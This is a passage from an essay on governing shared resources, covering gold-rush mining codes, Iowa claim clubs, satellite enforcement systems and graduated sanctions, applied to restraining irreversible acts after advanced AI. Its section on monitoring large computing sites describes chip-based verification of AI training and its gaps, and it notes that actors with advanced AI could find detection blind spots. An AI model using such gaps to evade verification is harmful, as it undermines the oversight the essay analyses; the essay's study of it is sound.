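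The work rule is awkward for a community that wants its members to wait, because a miner who paused lost the claim to one who kept working. But miners could suspend the rule. The Gold Mountain district passed a code on 30 December 1850 that let claims stand without tools or work until April, and at Kelsey miners could leave their claims idle from July to November. Winter weather or a shortage of water would have hampered work in those months anyway, so miners lost little by pausing. A long reflection would need claims that survived disuse for centuries, including in years when using them would be very profitable.

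### Claim clubs at the land auction

Settlers in the Midwest wanted farmland, which the federal government surveyed and then auctioned for at least $1.25 an acre. Many moved in before the sale, built cabins and cleared fields, which they could lose to a higher bidder. They formed claim clubs to record and defend members' claims until the auction. About 20,000 squatters were waiting when the first Iowa sales opened in 1838 and 1839, according to *Cash Sales, 1820-1840*, and by 1841 they had organised at least 18 clubs, usually one in each township.

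The Johnson County club, which Our Iowa Heritage dates to March 1839, eventually had 285 members. Like other clubs, it elected officers and kept a register of claims. Members paid fees towards arbitration, and anyone who defied the club risked a boycott, ostracism or force, according to *Market Protection of Property Rights*, an essay on a libertarian website.

*History of Public Land Law Development* describes the auction at Burlington, Iowa. Wealthy buyers and moneylenders filled the hotels, and some lenders offered settlers credit at 50% interest. Before the bidding, two federal officials read out an 1830 law that threatened severe punishment for anyone who combined with others to prevent competition, and the settlers smiled. The claim club's bidder stood beside the auctioneer. Whenever a registered tract came up and its claimant could pay, he bid $1.25 an acre, nobody bid against him,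 and the claimant got the land. On 11 tracts that no settler had claimed, competition pushed the price as high as $2.86 an acre. At that price, a 160-acre farm would have cost about $258 more than at the club's price.

The clubs long had a reputation as frontier democracy at its best. The historian Benjamin Shambaugh estimated around 1900 that Iowa had once had more than 100, and portrayed them as poor settlers' defence against speculators. In 1958 Allan Bogue could confirm only 26. He then compared the three surviving registers with county land records, person by person, and found that many members were speculators themselves. They claimed more than the 160 acres that federal law allowed, traded claims freely and seldom completed a purchase when the land office opened.

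Richards and Swierenga, in *The Fort Dodge Claim Club, 1855-1856*, report figures that support Bogue. The club's 255 members registered over 83,000 acres, an average of about 320 each. The rules required small improvements every month but did not require anyone to live on the land, and agents filed claims for people who lived elsewhere. Fifty-eight members sold all or part of their claims before the government sale, and only 68 ever bought any of the land they had claimed.

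By then Congress had given settlers a legal alternative. Under the Preemption Act of 1841, a family living on up to 160 acres of public land could buy it at the minimum price before any auction. In 1856 two newcomers, Busey and Carr, built cabins on empty land that club members had registered, and the federal land office accepted their filings. Most of the club marched out to remove them. Carr and his wife stood in their doorway with guns and refused to talk, and the crowd left them alone. Busey talked with the club's men, who got close enough to disarm him, then whipped, tarred and feathered him. The club ended after a court convicted four men and imposed a nominal fine.

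Charles Richards had been Carr's lawyer and wrote this account from memory forty years later, so it is hardly neutral. But the register and the land records confirm what he wrote about speculation. Farming and speculation also overlapped more than the old picture implied. *Cash Sales* notes that most settlers hoped to make some money by reselling land, and *History of Public Land Law Development* counts the protection of improved farms among the clubs' main aims. Bogue's evidence comes from three registers and may not describe every club.

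Bogue's study is about who profited, while the political scientist Ilia Murtazashvili asks how property institutions change. In *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights*, he argues that clubs often pushed the state aside while they defined property for themselves, but that members eventually needed the state's power to get legal title. Burlington fits this description well. The settlers ignored a federal law at the auction to get federal deeds, because a club could silence rival bidders but could not issue a title that a court in another state would recognise.

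The miners, too, came to rely on the state. In 1851 California instructed its courts to decide mining cases by local custom wherever this did not conflict with state law. After 1859 attention shifted to the Comstock Lode, a rich silver deposit in Nevada. Miners there had to sink deep, expensive shafts, and a vein could run under a neighbour's boundary, so marking a claim by leaving a shovel in a hole no longer settled many disputes. The economist Gary Libecap found in 1978 that as the value of the ore rose, legislatures and courts defined mineral rights more precisely. This extends Umbeck's reasoning about value from camp meetings to statutes. Congress largely confirmed the miners' system in laws of 1866, 1870 and 1872, and gave up hope of raising much revenue from mines on public land.

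### Who paid

The miners' rules kept the peace among people who were about equally well armed and could all vote. Eight of the 52 codes that Clay and Wright tabulate restricted foreign miners. Under Jacksonville's code, no one who came directly from a foreign country could take a claim. In April 1850 the new California legislature went further and charged every noncitizen miner $20 a month, when hired hands in the area earned about $3 a day. Some miners blamed the tax for a wave of robberies and murders, because it had left many foreigners without work. Newspaper editors protested, as did merchants who had lost customers, and the legislature repealed the tax in 1851, then brought it back the next year at $3 a month. Umbeck doubts that this lower fee held foreign miners back much. But Americans also expelled foreigners from the diggings by force, so the amount of the tax understates what foreigners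 lost.

Native Californians were at first a large part of the workforce. Umbeck's preferred estimate for 1848 is just over 9,000 miners, and including Native workers could raise it above 20,000. Some traders cheated Native workers by using weights heavier than an ounce, though competition had raised their pay to about $20 a day by that autumn. They gained no secure place in the system of claims that followed, which gave land to whoever had worked it first but counted only work done after the newcomers arrived.

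McDowell (2022) writes in *We the Miners* that the miners' law and democracy did not extend to "foreigners" and Indians, and that the majority let other Americans massacre Native people living near the diggings. The historian Benjamin Madley has estimated that non-Natives killed roughly 9,500 to 16,000 Native people throughout California between 1846 and 1873. Disease, hunger and forced labour killed many more. A miner who lost a claim could appeal to a jury of other miners, but Native Californians had no such forum, and the state paid for militia campaigns against them.

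The rules were no better at protecting people downstream. Miners knew that waste could ruin someone else's ground, and the Jacksonville code forbade them to throw dirt or stones onto a neighbour's claim. From the late 1850s, companies used hydraulic mining, in which jets of water washed whole hillsides through long troughs that trapped the gold. The rest went into the rivers. Gravel and silt raised the bed of the Yuba River, buried farms in the valley below and made floods worse. The farmers had no vote in the mining districts. Merchants, developers and equipment makers gained from more mining, and Clay and Wright find that legislatures and courts in the western states favoured rapid extraction.

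Edwards Woodruff, who owned property in the valley, sued one of the largest companies. In *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Company* (1884), a federal court permanently banned it from dumping debris into the Yuba and its tributaries. The company had argued that long custom permitted the dumping, but Judge Lorenzo Sawyer ruled that custom could not justify destroying other people's property. The court, which had authority over both the miners and the farmers, ruled about 25 years after hydraulic mining became common. Its ruling stopped the company from adding more debris, but the gravel already covering the farms remained.

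## Monitoring at scale with satellites and automated systems

In a small commons, users do much of the monitoring as they work, with almost no extra effort. A miner at Jacksonville, for example, could look up from his own claim to see whether anyone was working the next one.

Monitoring a resource from a distance means paying for inspectors and their travel, and officials who do not use the resource may misread the findings. Dietz and colleagues recount that in the 1980s, Canadian officials believed northern cod stocks were recovering and set generous catch limits. The officials had treated several distinct populations as one and relied on figures from the offshore fleet. Inshore fishers, who were catching ever smaller fish, doubted the estimates. The stock collapsed, and the government closed the fishery.

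Satellites make long-distance monitoring much easier, since a single pass can cover a forest that would take weeks to search on foot. A system for restraining post-AGI actors worldwide would need similar tools, and someone would still have to act on the information they collect.

### From sensor to penalty

Enforcement at a distance depends on six steps. A sensor records an act, a person or program detects it in the data, and an analyst attributes it to an actor. An alert then goes to someone able to intervene, that person responds, and an authority imposes a penalty if the act broke a rule.

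The United Nations Environment Programme launched the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) in 2023 to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, mainly from oil and gas sites. The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* describes how it works. MARS uses data from 35 satellites. Some scan whole regions for high concentrations, and others, with pixels about 30 metres across, locate the source. Detection is harder offshore, in mountains, and over snow or under cloud. An AI program searches every new image for plumes, and at least two experts independently review each candidate, checking for instance whether its shape fits the wind. Analysts then look up the site in databases of facilities and their owners, so an outdated record could lead them to the wrong company.

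UNEP emails an alert to the government one to seven days after the satellite pass. If the government has named an official to receive alerts, known as a focal point, that person should forward the alert to the operator. Otherwise the alert goes to the country's representative at UNEP, who may or may not pass it on.

According to the IEA, only about 12% of methane alerts received a reply in 2025, and a reply does not mean that anyone fixed the leak. In countries with a focal point, nearly a third of the sources got a response, and Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen answered almost every alert. In the 14 countries that had received alerts but had no focal point, the response rate was 2%. Governments that care about methane are probably more likely to appoint a focal point, so the appointment itself may explain only part of the gap.

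UN News' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports more than 5,000 alerts and just over 40 verified repairs by July 2026. By November, the number of repaired sources had reached 46, across 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). One leak can set off many alerts, so the success rate cannot be calculated by dividing repairs by alerts. In Algeria, one alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak, with a climate benefit comparable to taking half a million cars off the road each year.

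MARS cannot fine anyone, so the IEA advises governments to give their officials clear legal authority to make operators reply and repair leaks. Governments can also take such authority away. According to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in October 2026 that it would propose rescinding its Super Emitter Program. The programme requires operators to investigate very large leaks reported by approved outside groups.

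A weak link anywhere in the chain from sensing to penalty limits how many violations are penalized. Suppose that only 12% of alerts get a response, each of the other five links works 90% of the time, and failures are independent. About 7% of violations would then end in a penalty. Perfect sensing and detection would raise this to only 9%, while a 90% response rate would raise it to 53%.

Speed also matters. For the most urgent leaks, the IEA proposes that officials take up to two days to classify the alert and notify the operator, who then has ten days to act or draw up a plan. The original alert can take up to a week, so the leak could run for 19 days even if everyone met the deadlines. Stopping the leak would still be worthwhile, but 19 days after the release of a self-replicating technology, there might be nothing left to prevent. Overseers of such a technology would have to respond much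 faster, and to a precursor step (an earlier act that is still reversible).

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts if violations are rare. Suppose a system checks 100,000 sites for preparations for a forbidden act, and ten of them are making such preparations. The system detects 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is true.

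In general, the share of alerts that are true is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sites in violation, s the share of violations that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent sites that it flags. If a tenth of the sites were in violation, the same detector would be right about 91% of the time. An agency looking for leaks at known oil and gas sites is closer to this second case. A long reflection would, with luck, be closer to the first, with very few actors attempting anything irreversible.

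Further checks remove false alerts, which is one reason MARS uses expert reviews. If inspectors apply a second, independent test of the same quality to every flagged site, about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. After a third test, there are about 7 true alerts and hardly any false ones. By then, though, the tests have missed nearly three of the ten guilty sites. An environmental agency can tolerate that, but one miss could be too many when the act being monitored is irreversible. The tests also have to be independent, but an expert who looks at the same image as a program may make the same mistake about a patch of smoke.

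Overseers who must catch every violation have to accept many false alarms. They would need a cheap and harmless way to check each one, such as a short visit by inspectors, because forceful intervention at a thousand sites where nothing is wrong would itself do great damage. Villagers usually have the access that such a visit requires, but foreign inspectors may not.

### Trials of community monitoring

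The Indian studies of forest guards could not separate cause from effect. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, avoided this problem with coordinated randomised trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. They assigned 400 communities to monitoring and compared them with 347 others. The resource was forest in Liberia, Peru and Uganda, groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, and urban surface water in China. Trained, paid local monitors inspected the resource for about a year and reported their findings to their neighbours.

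Monitoring reduced resource use and made users more satisfied and better informed, all by modest amounts. Purohit, in a policy brief of the same title, reports that the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. Monitoring did not consistently make residents more committed to protecting the resource, as their commitment rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

In five of the countries, at least 80% of the communities did some monitoring in every quarter of the year. The exception was Brazil, where the partner organisations had less presence on the ground and some communities could not use the measuring equipment. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* also links the low uptake to the difficulty of coordinating leaders and residents. Groundwater is hard to monitor because nobody can see how much is left or how much a neighbour has pumped.

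In *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) describe a trial that added satellite alerts to community monitoring, involving 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. The communities averaged 486 people and about 65 square kilometres of land, so a clearing could go unnoticed until it was well under way. The organisers drew lots in front of indigenous leaders to choose 39 communities for the programme. Each chose three monitors, who received monthly alerts, walked to the places marked on a smartphone map and were paid for their patrols. The community then decided whether to confront the people responsible or call the authorities.

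In the first year, communities in the programme lost an estimated 8.4 fewer hectares of tree cover each, a reduction of about half the comparison group's average loss. The estimated reduction fell to 3.3 hectares in the second year. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first year runs from 19.4 fewer hectares lost to 2.6 more, so the data are compatible with no effect. In the half of the communities at higher risk, the estimated reduction was 22 hectares, but that interval also includes zero. The other half showed no sign of a reduction. Because each of the 39 communities was offered alerts, training and pay together, the trial cannot show how much the satellites contributed.

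Paid patrols also replaced unpaid ones, and residents became less willing to help protect the forest. The volunteer patrols had suffered from free-riding, so the change may have improved monitoring while the payments continued. But if the payments stop, a community could have fewer patrols than before they began.

Finding a clearing did not always help the monitors stop it. Outsiders did most of the cutting, often through private deals with individual residents. *Smartphones and Satellite Imagery* (Bewick and Ruiz, 2019) describes monitors in one remote community who spent weeks coordinating with the Peruvian authorities over the arrest of illegal loggers. The programme never started in two of the 39 communities, because illegal activity nearby made them unsafe for staff to visit.

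### Brazil's deforestation alerts

Since 2004, Brazil's national space agency has run DETER, a system that searches satellite images for new clearings in the Amazon. Environmental inspectors, who have the authority to issue fines, use its alerts to decide where to go.

Inspectors go where people are cutting down trees, so simply comparing places with many fines to places with few would be misleading. In *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) used cloud cover to solve this problem. DETER cannot detect clearing through clouds, so cloudy areas produce fewer alerts and receive fewer inspectors, for reasons unrelated to how much clearing anyone plans. The researchers estimated the effect of enforcement from these differences and found that it reduced deforestation. Their method assumes that clouds affect clearing only through enforcement. Rain also makes forest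 harder to burn, but this should make enforcement look less effective than it is.

*Command and Control*, an early version of the study, estimated that deforestation from 2007 to 2011 was 75% lower than it would have been without fines, and found no effect on local farm output. The working paper *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* adds that leakage, the displacement of illegal clearing to neighbouring areas, did not drive the results. Leakage would have made local enforcement look more effective than it was. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) also used cloud cover, and found that DETER-based enforcement reduced homicides in the region by about 15%.

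DETER continued to issue satellite alerts during Jair Bolsonaro's presidency, from 2019 to 2022, but the government cut back enforcement and deforestation rose. Deforestation has since fallen sharply. Brandão reports in *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano* (2026) that alerts covered 2,874 square kilometres between August 2025 and July 2026, 37% less than in the previous twelve months and the lowest figure since the series began in 2016. These totals cannot isolate the effect of enforcement, because crop prices, credit and weather also change. Together with the cloud studies, though, they suggest that alerts protect forests mainly when a government is willing to act on them.

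### Fishing vessels that do not report their position

Many large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, originally to avoid collisions, and researchers use these signals to map fishing. A crew can switch off the transmitter to hide, but satellite radar can still detect the ship, even at night and through cloud.

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, matched radar images from 2017 to 2021 with the positions vessels broadcast. About three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the public tracking data. Many were probably operating legally, since countries differ in which vessels must broadcast and some run private tracking systems. Radar can also detect a vessel but not identify its owner, so it is often unclear who is responsible for the activity detected.

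Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) combined radar with tracking signals to check marine reserves that ban industrial fishing, and found little to no industrial fishing in them. This is encouraging, although governments often place strict reserves where few boats fished to begin with.

### What satellites miss

Satellites can detect clearings, methane plumes and trawlers because they are large and outdoors. A laboratory that makes a dangerous organism can look exactly like a vaccine laboratory. Software leaves no trace that a satellite could record, and a stolen copy of an AI model fits on a few storage drives. A small self-replicating device might be invisible until it had spread. Overseers would have to find such things through inspections, purchase records or informants, or by looking for the equipment needed to make them.

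People also change their behaviour once they know what the sensors can detect. The first version of DETER could not reliably detect clearings smaller than 25 hectares. In the years after its launch, small clearings made up a growing share of the total. Landowners may have kept their clearings small to avoid detection, or enforcement may have stopped more of the large ones. Better satellites have since lowered the limit. An actor with advanced AI could probably find such gaps faster than a farmer could, though overseers could also use AI to look for them.

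### Monitoring large computing sites

The data centres that train the most capable AI models are easier to find than software. They contain many thousands of specialised chips and draw as much electricity as a city, and much of the large cooling equipment they need is visible from above. But an image of the building cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

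Research on verification therefore focuses on chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check that the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent anyone from secretly building up a large stock.

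*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and channels for whistleblowers. Combining several methods makes evasion harder and, if the methods fail for different reasons, reduces false alarms. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. The proposals cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so they would miss a dangerous model that someone could train or run on far fewer, and the number of chips needed tends to fall as AI methods improve.

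Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. Whoever owns the sensors can decide which violations others hear about. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the United States cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had supplied through a government programme. An institution that depended on one state's satellites would be exposed to the same pressure.

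UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) uses publicly available satellite images, so anyone can check its findings, and UNEP publishes its data on each leak 30 days after the alert. AI computing sites could not be as open, because they hold trade secrets and sometimes military secrets, and publishing a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of the inspection. Rival states would need equipment that proves compliance without revealing what the chips are working on, and each state would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with it.

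## Penalties that start small, and acts that cannot be undone

In June 1621 the farmers who shared a common at Exel, in the Netherlands, agreed that some of them were keeping too many sheep and decided to count every flock in September. Anyone over the limit would pay 6 stuivers (small coins) per extra sheep for a first offence and 12 for a second. They left the fine for a third offence open. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) quote the rule in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, a study of historical European commons. The rule is a typical graduated sanction, because the penalty rises each time the same person offends.

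### What a small fine does

In the earlier pasture example, a herder who adds a thirteenth animal gains $47 and costs the other four $48 between them. Suppose a guard notices every extra animal, and the herders set a fine of $10 for a first offence, $60 for a second and exclusion from the pasture for a third. The herder would still gain $37 from a first offence but would lose $13 on a second. A herder who cared only about money would therefore break the rule once and then stop. The others would lose $48 in one season, and the pasture would fully recover by the next year.

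The herders could prevent even that by starting at $60, but a heavy first fine has drawbacks. An offender who miscounted, or who took in a sick relative's cow, may feel cheated and start hiding animals or stop paying towards the guard. Excluding someone at once would also give that person less reason to care about the grass. In the simulations in *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators*, generous punishment became more common and strict punishment less common when players occasionally made mistakes in punishing.

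Much of the fine's value comes from its effect on people who did not break the rule. Ostrom and colleagues point out that some users never cooperate, and others cooperate only if they are sure free-riders won't exploit them. A $10 fine hardly deters a determined free-rider, but it shows the cautious herders that the guard is watching and that others are holding back too, so they have less reason to add animals themselves.

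The political scientist Margaret Levi called this behaviour quasi-voluntary compliance. She was writing about taxpayers, most of whom pay without a visit from the authorities but would resent paying if many others got away with paying nothing. Their compliance is voluntary because they choose to pay, but only "quasi" so because the state punishes the evaders it catches. Elinor Ostrom applied the idea to commons in *Governing the Commons*.

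Graduated fines were less common in practice than their place among the design principles suggests. De Moor and colleagues coded the written rules of 24 commons over several centuries. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the ten Dutch commons, 1% in the seven Spanish ones and zero in the seven English ones. Only 42% of Dutch and 45% of Spanish rules carried any penalty, compared with 79% in England, where a manorial court made and enforced the rules and commoners had less control. De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who help make rules need less punishment to follow them, which fits Levi's idea.

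But the archives record only formal penalties. A first offender may often have received a private scolding that nobody wrote down, and a scolding followed by a fine is also a graduated sanction.

### Experiments with talk and fines

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people can keep agreements without an outside enforcer. Members of some groups could only talk, members of others could only fine each other, and members of the rest could do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) gives the results, along with those of a later experiment in which groups made their own rules.

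Players received either 10 or 25 tokens each round and divided them between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a common pool, which paid well until the group put in too much. With 25 tokens, they could overuse the pool much more severely. Among groups that could neither talk nor impose fines, those with 10 tokens per player earned 37% of the maximum, while those with 25 overused the pool so much that they earned slightly less than nothing.

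| Groups with 25 tokens per player | Share of maximum earnings | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | no agreements |
| Fines only | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain | no agreements |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| One talk, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | not reported |
| Own rules and fines (4 groups) | 93% | 4% |
| Chance to make rules, but no agreement (2 groups) | 56% | 42% |

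Standard game theory predicts that none of these changes will matter. Players could not enforce promises made in discussion, and because decisions were anonymous, they learned only whether the group's total exceeded the agreed amount. Yet talk alone raised earnings greatly. In the 10-token games it brought groups close to the maximum earnings, and players broke their agreement on only 19 of 368 occasions. A complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often persuaded the offender to return to the agreement.

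Fines did little good when players didn't talk to each other. Players paid 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents, and mostly fined people who had overused the pool. But a few seem to have taken blind revenge on the more restrained players, whom they suspected of fining them.

The groups that wrote their own rules did best. In this experiment, players who already knew the game could agree on how much to invest and how large the fines should be, and they set fines of 10 cents to $1. Only six groups took part, and each chose whether to adopt rules. The four that agreed on rules may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the difference between 93% and 56% probably overstates the effect of the rules.

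The talking groups also broke more of their agreements when the temptation was greater, 5% with 10 tokens and 13% with 25. Even the best groups broke 4% of theirs. A group can come close to the maximum at that rate because each violation costs the others a little money in one round, but the rate would be far too high if one violation could end the game for everybody.

### Rising penalties compared with fixed ones

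The fines in these experiments did not rise with a player's record. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) compared graduated fines with strict ones in a laboratory commons game. The experimenters imposed the type of fine in some groups and let players choose it in others. Graduated fines worked better in the long term, and there was partial support for letting players choose. The delay makes sense, because graduated fines can work fully only after players have built up a record.

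In computer models, "graduated" often has a different meaning. In *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020) studied fines that rise with the number of offenders in a group, regardless of any offender's past behaviour. Their model has a population of 100 that meets in groups of four. Each member starts with 1 unit and can contribute 0.1. If at least three contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise everyone loses it with probability r, which represents the risk of a disaster such as dangerous climate change. Some contributors, called punishers, also pay a tax of 0.03 towards an institution that fines non-contributors 0.3.

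In the graduated version, if one member of a group of four doesn't contribute, that member pays about half the top fine, because the other three can still reach the target. If two don't contribute, the group falls short and each of them pays more than 90% of the top fine. The tax can also be graduated, so that the institution costs little when there are few people to punish.

When the risk of disaster was low, groups reached the target more than three times as often under graduated fines and taxes as under fixed ones. Graduating only the fine produced more contributors but few additional punishers, since people still preferred to let others pay for enforcement. Couto and colleagues also found that many small institutions did considerably better than a single global one.

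That last result is encouraging for polycentric governance, but it comes from a model in which disaster is not permanent. Players who lose everything play again and can copy those who did better, so the population can go through many disasters and learn from them.

Graduated fines don't produce the most cooperation in every model, either. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, simulated 2,500 players whose fines depended on how much they contributed. Strict punishment produced more cooperation when players always met the same neighbours, while graduated punishment produced more when they met people at random. This doesn't fit well with the usual view of commons, in which graduated sanctions suit neighbours who deal with each other all their lives. But the simulated players could not talk or explain a mistake, and being able to do so is among the main reasons for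 starting with small penalties in a real village.

### When the first offence does all the damage

A schedule of rising penalties has its main effect on second and later offences. The herders could accept that because a first offence cost them $48 and did no lasting harm. Suppose instead that the first offence causes a permanent loss, L, to everyone. If q is the chance that anyone commits it, the expected harm is

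q × L

Penalties for second and third offences come too late to reduce L. They could reduce q only if the actor wanted to keep the leniency given to first offenders, and an actor that needs to offend only once has no use for it afterwards.

The obvious solution is a severe first penalty. A penalty F deters an actor that cares only about gains and losses if

p × F > G

where G is what the actor expects to gain from the act and p is the chance that others will catch it and make it pay. But F cannot be larger than what the actor has to lose. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion expects to gain $4 billion by releasing a self-replicating machine. If it has a 50% chance of losing everything, its expected penalty is $5 billion, and it holds back. If the release would itself make the firm harder to punish, p might fall to 30%. The expected penalty is then $3 billion, and the others have nothing more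 to threaten it with.

In the worst cases p is close to zero. A state that expected an act to give it lasting power over its rivals would not expect to pay them a fine. If a replicator killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish its makers. The prospect of their own deaths is a stronger deterrent than any fine, so the people most likely to release it are those who underestimate the danger or do not mind dying.

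A laboratory that lets a replicator escape by accident never weighed the gain from releasing it against the penalty. The threat of a severe penalty might make its staff more careful, but it would also give them a reason to hide the escape during the first hours, when others might still contain it.

Severe penalties are also dangerous when most alerts are false, as in the earlier monitoring example. Ruinous penalties based on an alert alone would nearly always hit innocent actors, who would then have good reason to leave the system or resist inspection.

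It is also harder to reassure participants that the rules are being enforced when the only offence is an irreversible act. In a village, people know the guard is watching because he regularly catches someone grazing an extra cow. A system that successfully prevents irreversible acts will never catch anyone committing one. Twenty years without an offence might mean that monitoring works, or that nobody has yet tried. Actors who restrain themselves only if others do would have little evidence that monitoring works.

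### Learning by trial and error

Commons users often learn which rules work by trying them. Ostrom regards every policy as an experiment that may fail, because even simple changes have effects that are hard to predict. For example, letting fewer people into a forest reduces the number tempted to steal timber, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a theft or help pay for a guard, so theft could increase.

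Ostrom and colleagues argue that when many communities try different rules at the same time, an error is no less likely for any one resource, but the chance of disastrous errors for all the resources in a region is greatly reduced. Suppose ten fishing villages choose their rules independently, and each set of rules has a 20% chance of destroying the local fishery. On average two fisheries will fail, but the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten million. If a ministry imposes one set of rules everywhere, with the same 20% chance of being wrong, the average loss is still two, but there is a 20% chance of losing every fishery. When villages choose their own rules, those that chose badly can also copy those that chose well.

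The argument depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the errors are independent. If all ten villages follow the same biologist's advice, and there is a 5% chance that this advice will ruin all their fisheries, the chance of losing everything is at least 5%, however much the villages differ in other ways. Sharing experience can also make errors less independent, because it can spread bad rules as well as good ones.

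The other assumption is that each error stays local. If the failure of any one fishery destroyed the rest, ten independent experiments would have an 89% chance of losing them all, compared with 20% under the ministry's single rule. The variety that protects local commons would then be the main source of danger.

Learning by trial and error also requires mistakes that one can recover from. In Ostrom's account of laboratory games in which players could not talk to each other, investment in the pool rose and fell in waves. Many players followed a rule of thumb, putting in more if the pool had paid over 5 cents per token in the last round and less if it had paid under 5 cents. They discovered the limit by exceeding it, cut back, and exceeded it again. Peter Deadman found the same waves in 1997 when he programmed artificial agents with similar rules. Players could repeat the mistake because the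 pool recovered after a bad round. If the damage had been permanent, they might have had no chance to adjust after first exceeding the limit.

### Penalising the steps that come first

One way to keep graduated sanctions is to apply them to the steps that lead up to an irreversible act. A first offence might then be buying restricted equipment without registering it. Others could reverse the purchase and would still be able to penalise the offender.

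Some commons already had rules of this kind. In 1617 the Dutch town of Coevorden required owners to have their animals branded and registered before putting them on the common, to prevent fraud. De Moor and colleagues report that an owner who brought in unbranded animals paid a fine of one daalder. Anyone who still had not branded them eight days after a further warning paid another daalder, and an owner who ignored a third warning lost the animals. Leaving an animal unbranded did not itself use up more grass, but it made it harder for officials to tell whose animal it was.

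Of Coevorden's 99 graduated sanctions, 25 concerned failures to brand horses, bury dead animals or maintain fences and ditches. Such failures are easy to correct early, but a farmer can lose a crop if a fence stays broken. The last penalty for unbranded animals was confiscation. It took away the means of offending, so it would have worked even on an owner who did not mind paying fines.

For a dangerous technology, overseers could combine several tools:

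- With permits, an actor must get approval before it acquires the equipment. Overseers can then intervene because a permit is missing, without having to prove what the actor intended.
- A bond is money that the actor deposits in advance and forfeits if it breaks the conditions. Nobody has to collect from an offender afterwards, though a bond cannot deter an actor that expects to gain more than it deposited.
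- Staged tests let a developer try a machine in a sealed room before a larger enclosed site, with a fresh decision at each stage. This is safe only if every stage is itself reversible, and a machine that behaves well in a small test may not do so in a larger one.
- Overseers can suspend an offender's access to something it needs from others, such as computing power, special materials or a launch site. They can restore access if the alert turns out to be false.

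Penalties should depend on how close the actor is to the irreversible act as well as on its record. A repeat offender that registers late might get a visit and a small fine, but unauthorised assembly of a complete device would justify immediate seizure even if the actor had never broken a rule. False alarms would also do less harm, since most would lead to nothing worse than a visit. Overseers would build up a steady record of minor violations caught and corrected, which could reassure actors whose restraint depends on that of others.

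An act that requires several precursor steps is easier to stop than an act that requires one. If an actor must complete three steps, and overseers have an independent 60% chance of stopping it at each, about 6% of attempts will get through. With a single step, 40% would. But the chances may not be independent, because an actor that can hide one purchase can probably hide the next in the same way. Close to 40% of attempts could then get through even with three steps.

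Overseers would also have to act on early violations, when the harm is still hypothetical and confrontation is unpleasant. Raalterwoold, another Dutch common, addressed a similar temptation to overlook violations in a 1704 rule. Anyone who grazed sheep or cut turf inside a marked area owed two gold guilders, and a sworn official who failed to report the offence owed four times as much.

The approach fails if the precursor steps cannot be detected or look the same as ordinary work, such as vaccine research. Requiring permits for all laboratory equipment would bring a dangerous laboratory under inspection, but it would also burden every harmless one, and inspectors might still not be able to tell which was dangerous.

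It also fails if overseers cannot detect the step, agree on a response and carry it out before the actor finishes. Coevorden's eight days of grace did no harm because branding a cow was not urgent. A response time of 19 days, as for urgent methane leaks, would be fast enough if building a replicator took a year after the first suspicious purchase, but too slow if it took a week. Advanced AI could leave overseers less time by speeding up design and manufacture, although it could also help them respond sooner.

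Actors might also take most of the steps legally. A state with a large fleet of fast probes for exploring the outer planets would already have much of what it needs to send one to another star. The remaining preparations might be small and quick, so overseers would have needed to limit the fleet years earlier, before anyone intended to misuse it.

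## When one actor is enough to break restraint

Permits, bonds and inspections can make any one actor less likely to commit an irreversible act. The overall danger also depends on how many actors could commit it and how much harm one can do alone. A single release of a self-replicating technology could be enough to endanger everyone.

### How individual conduct adds up

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what each person provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that supply can follow other rules. His example is Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike on their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the least careful citizen determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. Under the opposite rule, best shot, only the largest contribution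 counts. If several countries try to deflect an asteroid, one success protects them all.

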